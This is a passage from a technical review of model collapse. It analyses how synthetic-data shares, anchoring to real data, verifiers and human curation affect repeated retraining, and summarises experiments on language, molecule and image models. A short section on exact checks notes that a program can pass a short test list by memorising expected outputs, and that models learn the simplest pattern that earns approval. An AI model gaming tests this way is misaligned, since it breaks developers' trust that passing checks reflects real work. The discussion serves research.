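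Two pools with the same synthetic share can also have different errors, depending on how the synthetic data were generated. Suppose again that a model adds 1 centimetre to the average height it learned, and that a pool is 90% synthetic. If all the synthetic heights were generated in one batch by a model trained on real data, the pool's average is 0.9 centimetres too high. If they were added one at a time, with the model retrained on the whole pool before each addition, most came from models that had already learned from generated heights, and the average is about 2.3 centimetres too high.

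A cap on the synthetic share can also be too strict. Under the convergence criterion for fresh real data, a perfect learner can reach the real distribution even as the synthetic share of its pool approaches 100%. Checking synthetic data also changes their value. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) relates the results of retraining on filtered data to the quality of the verifier, which the synthetic share does not measure.

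### A constant share leaves a constant error

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng, Arjun Subramonian and Julia Kempe study what happens when the training set grows but its synthetic share stays the same. Their basic model is linear regression with d inputs. Real examples get their labels from one rule, plus random noise of variance σ². Synthetic examples get theirs from a slightly different rule. The quality of the synthetic data is a number c², the average squared gap between the labels that the two rules give to the same input. If p is the synthetic share and the total number of examples n is much larger than d, the test error on real data is approximately

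σ² d/n + p² c².

The first term is ordinary random error, which vanishes as n grows. The second does not depend on n. With more data, the regression converges to a blend of the two rules with weights 1 − p and p. The blend differs from the real rule by a fraction p of the gap between them, so its squared error is p² c².

This is the source of the published abstract's claim that as little as one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving performance. The claim is correct in the limit, but most training sets would be too small for the effect of such a tiny share to be noticeable. With 100 inputs and σ² and c² both equal to 1, the floor is 0.01 if 10% of the examples are synthetic, and random error falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If one in 1,000 is synthetic, the floor is one millionth, and random error falls to that level only at 100 million examples, or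 a million per input.

The experiments partly fit the formula. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed as the synthetic share rose, and eventually stopped. They also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a mix of children's stories and good imitations written by another GPT-2. In this experiment, moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement. They expect a plateau to follow, but did not observe one.

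The theorem describes a single round of mixing with c² fixed, which assumes that the synthetic rule stays the same distance from the real one however much data there is. In a loop with fresh real data, each model can be better than the last, and its synthetic data improve too. The floor therefore does not contradict Turgeman and Tirer's finding that a Gaussian model converges at any fixed positive share of fresh data. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that if each new model generates the synthetic part of the next training set, the floor shrinks by a factor of p² per round, and after enough rounds the error again falls in proportion to 1/n. In their simulations, though, this procedure still did worse than training on the real half of the data alone.

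If the model also has a constant systematic error, the synthetic data stop improving at some point, and the floor returns.

### The bound that makes synthetic data exponentially scarce

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive a much stricter limit in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* Their model chooses the next token by copying the proportions in its training data, so its only error is random. In every round, it trains on the same N real samples plus n samples from the latest model. They prove an upper bound on the expected distance between any later model and the first one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. This bound grows exponentially with n. It therefore stays below a chosen tolerance only if n grows no faster than the logarithm of N, and they conclude that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than real data.

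The numbers are startling. With a million real samples, 100 possible tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem permits seven synthetic samples.

But this is a sufficient condition, and a direct calculation shows that it is very far from necessary. The real samples make up N/(N + n) of each training set, so a deviation in the latest model enters the next one multiplied by n/(N + n). The n new samples add their own noise, with a total variance of at most 1/n across all tokens. The expected squared deviation, summed over the tokens, therefore levels off at no more than

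n/(N(N + 2n)),

which is below 1/(2N) for every n. This converts into a distance of at most the square root of s/(2N), where s is the number of tokens. In the example that is 0.007, far inside the tolerance, whether the developer adds seven synthetic samples per round or seven billion.

The first model's own squared error is about 1/N, so in this set-up synthetic data can raise the expected squared error by at most half. Seddik and colleagues' formula for how concentrated the model's probabilities become gives the same figure. The requirement that synthetic data be exponentially scarce comes from the method of proof. Reusing the real data here does prevent what Seddik and colleagues call total collapse, in which one token has all the probability, provided that the real sample for that context contains at least two different tokens.

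They also tested a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the works of Shakespeare, one character at a time. When it trained on synthetic text alone, its predictions moved steadily away from the first model's, but they stayed close when each round included the original text.

### Someone has to measure the share

A cap on the synthetic share is reliable only if developers can measure that share accurately. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, one detector caught 15% of AI text outside English. If a detector with that catch rate flagged 10% of a corpus, the true synthetic share would be about 67%, ignoring false alarms.

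Developers who know how often a detector misses synthetic documents can correct for those misses and get a good estimate of the synthetic share, even without knowing which documents are synthetic. They can then tell whether a corpus exceeds the cap, but they can bring it back under only by adding documents whose origin is certain or by dropping whole sources.

Developers who can label every sample as real or synthetic have better options than a cap. Dohmatob and colleagues examined one option, giving real and synthetic examples different weights. As the training set grows, the best weight for synthetic examples of fixed quality goes to zero, so the developer should drop them. Both this method and the repeated mixing described above need reliable labels, and Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that labelling and repeated retraining are practical at scale.

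### Anchoring stops the drift

The case against share rules is weaker when the rules apply to training weights. Anchoring gives the original real data a fixed weight w and the synthetic data the remaining 1 − w, so the real data keep their influence however large the synthetic pool grows. For example, a hospital with 1,000 real records and a million synthetic ones could give the real records a weight of 0.1 by counting each of them about 111 times as heavily as a synthetic one.

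Suppose the average of the training mixture is already a distance d from the real average, and the model adds a bias b each time. Its output is then off by d + b. In the next mixture this output has weight 1 − w, and the real data pull with weight w towards zero displacement. The drift stops when

d = (1 − w)(d + b), so d = (1 − w)b/w.

Suppose real data make up a share w of the training mixture, and each model's output has 10% less variance than the mixture it was trained on. The mixture's variance v, as a fraction of the true variance, then settles where v = w + (1 − w) × 0.9v, which gives v = w/(0.1 + 0.9w).

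| Weight on the original real data | Displacement when the bias is 1 cm | Variance left when the output has 10% too little |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.43 cm | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 cm | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 9 cm | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 99 cm | 0.09 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 |

These limits hold on every schedule, so with anchoring the error stays bounded and the output keeps some diversity. The claim is therefore false in two of its alarming senses. The displacement has the same formula as it would with a steady supply of fresh real data with share w, so for a constant bias, reusing old real data works as well as collecting new data.

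Fresh real data pull the model towards the real distribution, while reused real data pull it towards the original sample, including its errors. If the 100 people in that sample happened to be 1 centimetre taller on average than the population, a model anchored to it would keep that 1-centimetre error in every later generation.

The limits can also take a long time to reach. If the synthetic data accumulate, the average covers half the remaining distance only when the synthetic part has grown by a factor of 2^(1/w), where w is the weight. That factor is four for a weight of 0.5, but 1,024 for a weight of 0.1 and about 10^30 for a weight of 0.01, so no pool in practice would drift 99 centimetres. The variance changes faster, and at a weight of 0.01 it gets halfway to its limit when the synthetic part has grown about 580-fold.

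### A guarantee with reused real data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, gave an early proof that reused real data can stabilise the loop. Every round trains on the same real dataset together with λ synthetic samples per real one, all from the latest model, and each model starts from its predecessor's parameters. They first assume unlimited samples, which removes random error. Let ε be the distance between the real distribution and the best model in the family. The loop then returns to that best model if it starts close enough to it and

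λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model, and L measures how much that sharpness depends on the data. Even if the model family can represent the real distribution exactly, so that ε is zero, the condition requires λ below one half, which means a synthetic share below one third.

They stress that the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. It isn't necessary for a plain average, because each round multiplies the displacement by λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for every λ. The loop is stable at any synthetic share below 100%, and the share only determines how fast it recovers.

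A second theorem allows for finite samples and imperfect training. Each round's error adds to what remains of the earlier errors, so the total is roughly one round's error divided by the fraction that each round corrects. For the average, this is the earlier anchoring result, in which an anchored model's output is off by d + b = b/w. Bertrand and colleagues therefore show that, with high probability, the model stays near the best one in its family, and they emphasise that this needs no fresh data. The model avoids unbounded error and vanishing diversity, but it does not reach the real distribution.

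Their experiments used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, retraining was stable at every ratio they tried, up to one synthetic image per real image. On small photographs of faces, the same method was stable only when λ was below one half, and at one-to-one the image quality sometimes kept getting worse. Retraining with a 50% synthetic share was stable on one dataset but not reliably stable on the other, which is direct evidence that the share alone does not determine whether retraining is stable.

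### Guarantees with fresh real data

The best weight for real data depends on how much synthetic data there is and on what is kept from earlier rounds. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study a loop in which each round adds n fresh real samples and m synthetic samples from the previous model. The developer discards all older data, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. The previous model is then the only record of earlier real samples, so its output carries information that the new real batch lacks.

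With weight w on the real data and k = n/m, they show that the long-run squared error of an average is

(w² + (1 − w)² k)/(2w − w²)

times the error of a single real batch. The best weight is (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, and at that weight the multiple equals the weight itself. When the two batches are the same size, both are 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is then 38% lower than with the new real batch alone.

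Pooling real and synthetic data is never optimal, and it gets worse as the synthetic share grows. With 100 synthetic samples for every real one, pooling gives the real data a weight of about 1%, and the resulting error is 0.50 times that of a single real batch. The best weight is about 9.5%, which cuts the error to 0.095, about a fifth as much. The synthetic share is the same in both cases, but only a developer who can tell real data from synthetic data can use the better weight.

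He et al. define collapse as an error that stays above some fixed level however large the real batches are. Any fixed positive weight on fresh real data avoids collapse when estimating an average. But if the batch size is fixed, the error still levels off above zero, because the influence of earlier batches fades with each round.

Their analysis also assumes that the model has no systematic error, and the weight that minimizes random error can leave a large bias. With equal batches and the golden-ratio weight, a model with a 1-centimetre bias settles 0.62 centimetres from the true value. With 100 synthetic samples per real one and a weight of 9.5% on the real data, the same model settles about 9.5 centimetres away.

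*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, September 2026) focuses on systematic error. It extends the earlier model of sampling temperature by adding μ fresh human samples to an accumulating pool for every synthetic one. Earlier work had derived a minimum for μ using the straight-line distance between distributions, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Two distributions spread evenly over separate halves of 10,000 outcomes share no outcomes, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. The Fisher-Rao distance, which comes from the geometry of probability distributions, is at its maximum for such a pair, whatever the number of outcomes.

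With this measure, they prove that the model converges to a region around an equilibrium if μ is above a threshold. At the equilibrium, the pull of the human data balances the distortion from the temperature, so the equilibrium differs from the human distribution but gets closer to it as μ grows. The size of the region depends on the training error. The theorem therefore rules out the outcomes in which one token takes over or all tokens become equally likely, but still allows bounded drift.

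The threshold depends on the temperature, the training error and the probability of the rarest outcome, as well as on the ratio of human to synthetic data. In the earlier example of two tokens with shares of 60% and 40%, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, it requires about 16 human samples per synthetic one, even though at one-to-one the more common token's share settles at 63%, close to the true 60%. With more outcomes, the requirement grows at least as fast as the square of their number. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens at a temperature near 1 would need at least two million human samples per synthetic one, which in practice means using no synthetic data. Like the bound for token counts, the threshold is a sufficient condition, not an estimate of how much human data a language model needs.

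### One outside data point

At the other extreme, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi found in *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) that one data point can be enough to prevent collapse. They study exponential families under replacement, where each model is fitted only to M samples from its predecessor. In this setup, the model collapses to a few possible outputs. They then add either m points per round from an outside distribution q or a prior, which is a preference for some parameter values that the developer builds in before seeing any data.

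In the long run, the probability of finding the model at a parameter setting θ is then proportional to

p_0(θ)^(2u) × exp(−2m × KL(q, θ)),

where p_0 is the prior, u is 1 if the developer uses it and 0 if not, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outside distribution and the model. If these values have a finite total, the model never gets stuck. M does not appear, so even one outside point per round can prevent collapse against any number of generated ones.

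The coin example shows how weak this guarantee is. Suppose each round consists of a very large number of generated tosses and one fresh toss of a fair coin. By the formula, the model's probability of heads is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in the long run. The model never gets permanently stuck on heads or tails, but at any given time it is as likely to give heads a 5% chance as a 50% chance. Its expected squared error is 0.083, more than three times that of a model trained once on ten real tosses.

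Whether the outside data are fresh also matters. In the theory, the outside points are new draws in each round. If the developer reused a single real toss that came up heads, the model would end up generating only heads. Reusing one data point can still work when it contains more variety. In one simulation, Jangjoo and colleagues modelled ten switches that are each up or down. In every round they added the same point, with two switches up and eight down, to 50 generated points, and the model did not collapse.

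A prior needs no real data, but it pulls the model towards whatever the developer assumed. It can preserve diversity without bringing the model closer to the truth, and it does not always preserve diversity. For a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, Jangjoo and colleagues found that an exponential prior alone still let the average count fall to zero, while a small amount of outside data prevented this. They write that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the outside distribution. King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), goes further, suggesting that one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". It also mentions similar evidence in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network.

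A pool that keeps its data already avoids the kind of collapse that the single outside point prevents here, so the result adds little for such a pool. One point also barely helps against a constant bias. With 1,000 generated samples per outside point, the final displacement under the anchoring formula is 1,000 times the bias, so an error of 1 millimetre per round grows to 1 metre.

### What a share rule can secure

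A minimum weight on real data keeps the original sample at a fraction w or more of the training mixture, so nothing in that sample can become rarer in the mixture than w times its original frequency, whatever errors the model makes. If a phrase appears in one real sentence in 1,000 and the real data have a weight of 0.7, it will still appear in at least 0.7 sentences per 1,000 after any number of rounds. At a weight of 0.01, the guarantee is one sentence in 100,000, which is almost no protection. A cap on the pool's synthetic share gives the same guarantee, with w equal to one minus the cap.

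An average, such as mean height, has no similar protection, because a generated value can be arbitrarily far off. To keep the average of the training mixture within a distance D of the real sample's average, the developer must give the real sample a weight of at least b/(b + D), where b is the model's bias. The required weight therefore depends on the model. For a tolerance of 1 centimetre, it is 9% if the bias is 1 millimetre, 50% if it is 1 centimetre and 91% if it is 10 centimetres.

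A developer can find the bias b without new real data by comparing a model's output with its training data. But each feature has its own bias, so a weight that is safe for average sentence length may be far too low for how often the model uses a particular dialect. Developers can set the weight for the features they measure, but for all others they can rely only on the guarantee about frequencies.

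## The premise that the synthetic data are not curated

A loop can also take in outside information without new real data if someone selects, checks or corrects the synthetic samples before they enter the pool. In the coin example, ten tosses of a fair coin gave six heads, and a perfect learner stays at 60% heads forever. Suppose a curator knows that the coin is fair and keeps every generated tail but only two of every three generated heads. The accepted tosses are then half heads, and adding 90 of them brings the pool to 51 heads in 100. The error shrinks without new real tosses because the curator uses knowledge of the coin to choose the samples.

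Let a(x) be the probability that the curator accepts an output x, and A the average acceptance rate. T(Q) is, as before, the distribution of new data from a model trained on the pool Q. The accepted data then have the distribution

T(Q)(x) × a(x)/A.

For a perfect learner, T(Q) = Q, so the pool's distribution stops changing only when every kind of output left in it has the same chance of acceptance. Without curation, this is true from the start. If acceptance rates are fixed but differ, outputs with below-average rates become rarer until only those with the highest rate remain. The coin curator avoids this by accepting heads at a higher rate as their share of the pool falls, which requires knowing the true share.

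### A checker that rejects wrong answers

Most curators know less than this, such as only whether a given answer is right. Suppose a model learns to write programs that sort a list, and the pool starts with 100 human-written programs. Seventy use one correct method, twenty use another and ten have a bug. People also use a third correct method in 1% of their programs, but this sample has none.

Without curation, a perfect learner writes buggy programs 10% of the time at every generation. If a checker runs each generated program and rejects those that fail, the only buggy programs in the pool are the ten original ones. They make up 1% of the pool when it reaches 1,000 programs and 0.01% when it reaches 100,000. The third method's share stays at zero because the model never writes it, even though the checker would accept it.

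If the model did write the third method once in 100,000 programs, a pass/fail check would barely change that frequency. To raise it to 1%, the curator would have to reject about 99.9% of the other working programs, and would have to know that 1% is the right figure.

The checker has also moved the pool away from the real distribution, since 10% of the programs people write have bugs. Developers will usually welcome this change, but it means that curation can make a model better at a task while making it less faithful to its source.

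Small flaws in a checker accumulate just as small flaws in a model do. Suppose the checker has a time limit, and programs that use the second method exceed it 10% of the time. That method's share of the working programs falls from 22% to about 12% by the time the pool is 1,024 times its original size, and approaches zero if the pool keeps growing.

### When a verdict carries information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn the difference between these curators into a general condition. Let X be the source that the model should learn about, D the training data, Z the trained model and S any signal that affects which outputs are kept. Then

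I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where I(X; D) measures how much the data reveal about the source, and I(X; S | D) how much the signal reveals to someone who already has the data. They call a loop "information-open" if the last term is positive. In a closed loop the term is zero, which leaves the data-processing limit.

Random sampling supplies a variety of candidates but no information, and the signal supplies the information by favouring some candidates over others.

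Li and colleagues predict collapse in a closed loop because sampling and training errors lose some information in practice. This prediction fits the loop they define, in which new synthetic data replace the earlier data, but when data accumulate, the loss can remain small.

The condition sets only an upper limit, so a loop that meets it can still get worse. A signal can also have an effect without carrying information. If a curator keeps only programs with short variable names, the pool will fill with short variable names, even though this selection provides no information about what people write.

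### Verified data in linear regression

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Bingji Yi, Qiyuan Liu and colleagues, October 2025) analyzes how a verifier's errors affect repeated training on synthetic data. The model is a linear regression, first fitted to real data. In each round it generates new examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones. The verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients, which may be wrong. It accepts an example if the label is close enough to the estimate's prediction, but does not disclose the estimate.

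In the height example, the model's average starts with an expected squared error of 1 square centimetre. A verifier accepts any height within 20 centimetres (two standard deviations) of its own estimate of the average. If the model's average is above that estimate, the verifier rejects more tall heights than short ones. The average of the accepted heights is therefore closer to the verifier's estimate, and each round closes about 23% of the gap. The table assumes batches so large that they add no sampling noise.

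| Error in the verifier's own value | Expected squared error after one round | After ten rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 cm | 0.80 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 5 cm | about 2 | about 21 | 25 |

Filtering produces the short-term gain by trading variance for bias. It reduces the random error that comes from the model's small real sample, but adds part of the verifier's error. Yi and colleagues prove that one round of retraining improves the model when the verifier is accurate enough and the accepted batch is large enough. With a verifier that is 2 centimetres off, the first round helps, the second cancels the gain and every later round does harm.

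If the batches grow without limit, the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate, called its "knowledge center", and the real data no longer matter. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. With a window of 10 centimetres instead of 20, each round closes 71% of the gap between the model and the verifier's estimate. Because each round closes only part of the gap, even a perfect verifier with unlimited samples needs many rounds.

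Their theorem covers replacement, but a pool that keeps everything converges to the same value, the verifier's. In the height example, the gap to that value shrinks as (N/N_0)^(−0.23), so about a fifth of it is left when the pool has grown 1,024-fold. The steps have an infinite sum, so the pool converges to the verifier's value under any schedule.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator that had been trained on only 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and it kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds the best FID was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier the images degraded badly. The best verifier had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so the generator gained information from them through the verifier. With verifiers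 trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

The same holds for their experiment with news summaries. A small language model fine-tuned on an eighth of the dataset improved over the first rounds and then levelled off. The verifier scored its output against human-written summaries for the whole dataset.

They acknowledge that the theory measures a model's quality only by its distance from one true setting. It does not capture loss of variety, which can occur in a real generator even as its average output improves.

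### Why stricter checking can fail

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier with no bias. It has access to the true answers and accepts a generated answer if it lies within δ of the true one. The setting is again linear regression, but the inputs are random, so the check also affects which questions stay in the training set.

If the model generates with little randomness, its answers are wrong by roughly the model's own error. A strict check then keeps the questions the model already got right, and the next model learns little from them. Adding some noise to the answers helps, because some land near the truth by chance on questions the model would otherwise miss, but too much noise is harmful. When the check is strict relative to the noise and enough samples pass, the model's initial error shrinks by at least a constant factor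 each round.

A check on synthetic data can also be too strict when developers update only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computing power. As the check tightens, the error first falls and then rises, because fewer examples pass and errors in the frozen parameters affect which ones do.

Which examples are best to keep also depends on the model that generates them. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, prove for a simple classifier that, when the curator is excellent and data are plentiful, the curator should keep the hardest examples if the generator is strong and the easiest if it is weak. A model that has degraded over many rounds of training on synthetic data is a weak generator, so it falls under the second case.

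### How good a checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that a checker can make many mistakes and still be useful. Their theory concerns questions with two possible answers. The generator answers a fraction p of them wrongly, and the checker keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those kept if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

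p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Given unlimited data, the next model is perfect if p, the share of synthetic answers that are wrong before any checking, is below a limit, and gets every answer wrong if p is above it. The limit is one half without a checker and two thirds with a checker that passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones.

This depends on errors being scattered, so that the majority of answers is right for every kind of question. Yi and colleagues object that a real model's mistakes depend on the input. If a model always fails on one kind of question and the checker misses those failures, most answers to that kind of question will be wrong, however accurate the checker is on average.

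In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers performed worse than the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model outperformed the original once the checker let through at most about half of the wrong answers.

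### A model that checks itself

All of these checkers have information that the model lacks. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose that the model instead filter its own output by an internal confidence score. They derive finite-sample error bounds and conclude that this alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic. Whether this filtering adds any new information depends on several separate assumptions.

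A model that filters its own output is still a closed loop, because the score contains no outside information. The score is calculated from the model's parameters, which come from the pool and from random numbers, so I(X; S | D) is zero.

A model could curate its own output without any new information if it used its data better when judging an answer than when writing one. Feng and colleagues tested this on the eigenvalue task. They had the transformer produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix, and in 60.4% of cases at least one was within 1% of the truth. When the model chose the candidate to which it gave the highest probability, it was right 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than when it produced a single answer (20.2%), so its probabilities did not help it pick out the good answers.

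Keeping the synthetic data a model is most confident about assumes that confidence tracks correctness. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that training a model on its own labels has long been known to make it overconfident, since each round confirms the last. The paper also describes a nearly opposite method, by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, which ignores tokens the model is already very confident about and tolerates 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse.

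Curating synthetic data with a score assumes that the score keeps its meaning as the model changes. Li and colleagues trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether replies met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted a smaller share each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

A filter based on the model's confidence can remove rare cases. A language model's confidence in a word is often just the probability it gives that word. If the filter drops every word with a probability below 2%, a word that makes up 1% of real text survives only in the original data. Sampling at a very low temperature has much the same effect.

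None of this refutes the theorem of Fu and colleagues. A filter that removes a model's worst output can keep the error bounded without new information. A closed loop can be stable in their sense and still never correct errors inherited from the first real sample. Their result is therefore evidence against collapse in the sense of unbounded error, but not against the weakest sense of the claim.

When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on summaries that it had chosen from its own output, the new model did better than the old one. This is only an apparent counterexample, because the summaries covered news articles that the old model had not trained on, which were new real data. Selection by Llama-3, a better summariser, worked about as well as random selection, so a stronger model is not automatically a better checker.

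### Selection by human preference

When there is no right answer to check, people often choose among outputs by taste. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model retrained repeatedly on outputs chosen this way. Each output x has a reward r(x), and a user who sees K outputs picks each with probability proportional to e^(r(x)).

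They prove that if every model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average of e^(r(x)) rises in each round by an amount proportional to its variance. It stops rising only when all outputs have the same reward. The model converges to generating only the most preferred outputs that the first model could generate, in their original proportions.

Suppose a model draws sunsets and alleys equally often, and a user who sees one of each picks the sunset two times out of three. If users choose between two pictures at a time and the chosen pictures replace the training data each round, the share of alleys falls from 50% to about 2% in ten rounds. If the chosen pictures accumulate a few at a time, the share falls to about 9% by the time the pool has grown 1,024-fold. In both cases the share eventually approaches zero, even though users pick the alley over the sunset a third of the time.

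Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output shifted almost entirely to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded pictures the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

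Mixing in enough real data limits the drift, because picking one output in K can multiply the frequency of any picture by at most K. The bound on the drift applies when there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) synthetic samples per real one, which means a synthetic share below 25% when each choice is among four pictures.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to users who disagree. The loop still converges, but without real or other fixed reference data the outcome is unstable. If users like sunsets and alleys equally, the mixture stays the same, but with even the slightest overall preference for one, the other eventually disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if the reference data have a weight above 1 − 1/K, the same threshold as in the bound by Ferbach and colleagues.

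### Selection by someone who sees only part of the data

A curator who has seen only part of the real distribution can cause drift even while trying to be faithful to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (June 2026) considers hospitals and banks that may not share their records, so each judges synthetic data against its own. Xinbao Qiao and colleagues prove their power-law loss of variance for a curator that keeps the samples closest to its own reference point. They also show that the pool's average converges to that point.

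For example, a clinic whose patients average 165 centimetres might always keep the generated heights nearest to 165. If the population averages 170 with a standard deviation of 10, the model eventually generates only 165. It loses all diversity, but its error stays bounded because the squared distance from the real distribution levels off at 5² + 10², or 125 square centimetres.

The form of the selection rule matters as well as its bias. The clinic ranks its candidates and keeps, say, the best quarter, so it discards three quarters of every batch however good they all are. Under such a rule, the pool stops changing only when it has no variety left. A pass/fail check discards nothing once every candidate passes, which is why the sorting programs kept both of their methods in the original proportions.

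Qiao and colleagues generated four images with a diffusion model for every one they kept, and their reference images covered the classes very unevenly. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, random selection gave an FID of 106. Choosing the images nearest to the centre of the reference set gave 116, and matching the reference set's covariance gave 115. Both rules also did worse than random selection on STL-10, also a set of everyday photographs, but better on photographs of faces. Qiao and colleagues then combined the references of ten parties without exchanging the images themselves, which supplied the missing coverage of the real distribution and lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 71.

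### Exact checks and open-ended text

Proofs and programs are the most favourable case for curation. Li and colleagues trace systems that solve olympiad geometry problems and prove theorems in the proof checker Lean to a pattern in which the model proposes many candidates and software rejects the invalid ones. A proof checker tests only validity, and it gives the same verdict on a given proof in every round, however the model has changed.

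The information condition understates the value of such a check. Whether a proof is valid follows from the rules of logic, so a reasoner who knew the rules and had unlimited time would learn nothing new from the verdict. But a real model has limited computing power, and a verdict it could not have worked out itself is as useful as an outside fact. Loops with an exact check can therefore keep improving at the task without new human data.

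Even an exact check covers only what it tests. A program can pass a short list of tests by memorising the expected outputs. Li and colleagues expect models to learn the simplest pattern that earns approval, which may not be the one the developer intended. A proof checker also does not test whether a theorem is worth proving or whether its proof resembles those that people write.

For essays, conversation or fiction, the curator is a human reader or another model, and nothing settles a disagreement between them. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that outside arbitration of whether text is true is scarce, rather than text itself. Li and colleagues put stability first and count a fixed judge as a usable signal even if its standards are soft. A fixed judge keeps the standards from drifting, but by the result of Yi and colleagues, the model then approaches whatever that judge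 accepts.

Judging synthetic texts one at a time cannot ensure that the pool matches the real distribution, even if every judgment is correct. If a dialect word belongs in one sentence in 1,000, no single sentence is wrong for lacking it, so a curator could approve every sentence in a pool that has lost the word. To notice the loss, the curator would have to compare word frequencies across the whole pool with those in real text.

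## What experiments with accumulating data show

When no new real data arrive, whether drift stays bounded depends on whether the network's systematic error shrinks as the pool of training data grows. Researchers can find this out only by repeatedly training models and adding their output to the pool. Few have done this while keeping the original real data in the pool, and even in the runs with the largest language models, the pool grew only about tenfold.

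### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on three kinds of network, with a fixed stock of real data each time. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each generation the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the first, and a newly initialised model made one pass over the whole pool. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, but any fixed source can play that part in a test.)

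The team measured average loss per token on unseen real stories, where a lower loss means better prediction. The smallest model's loss was 1.82 after training on the real stories alone and 1.74 after three synthetic generations joined the pool. With replacement, the loss was 2.39 at the same point and 2.91 by the tenth model. Replacement still raised the loss to 2.18 when each model trained on as many synthetic stories as the accumulated pool would have held. The largest model's loss fell from 1.71 to 1.59 with accumulation and rose to 2.23 with replacement.

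The loss fell even though the synthetic stories contain no new information about the real ones. A side experiment on a fifth of the dataset suggests why. One pass over the real stories in that fifth gave a loss of 2.56, and accumulating synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28 by the fourth model. Three passes over the same real stories alone gave 1.99, with fewer training steps than the fourth model took, so the first model had not finished learning from its real data. The loss did not blow up under accumulation, but it may well have settled above what the real data could support, and the main experiments have no control that would show this.

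The second network, GeoDiff, generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. The first model was trained on 40,000 real examples. Over eight successive models, the test loss stayed roughly level when synthetic data were added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped with the first synthetic dataset and then rose little further.

The third test came out differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. Each generation added 163,000 synthetic faces. Under replacement, the models eventually generated only a single face. With accumulation, they still generated both men and women, but the error rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories almost disappeared from the generated faces. The same models could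 still accurately rebuild a real photograph of someone in glasses, so they had not lost the ability to represent them.

### Earlier runs that found only a delay

Two groups had tried accumulation before, and both reported degradation. Alemohammad's team accumulated data in half of one experiment, the StyleGAN2 run whose FID rose and then levelled off. Nearly all their other experiments drew a fixed-size dataset from the newest model. The plateau is hard to interpret. With equal batches, the logarithmic clock advances by 1.45 over the first five generations and by only 0.57 over the next five, so a drift that never stops would also appear to flatten.

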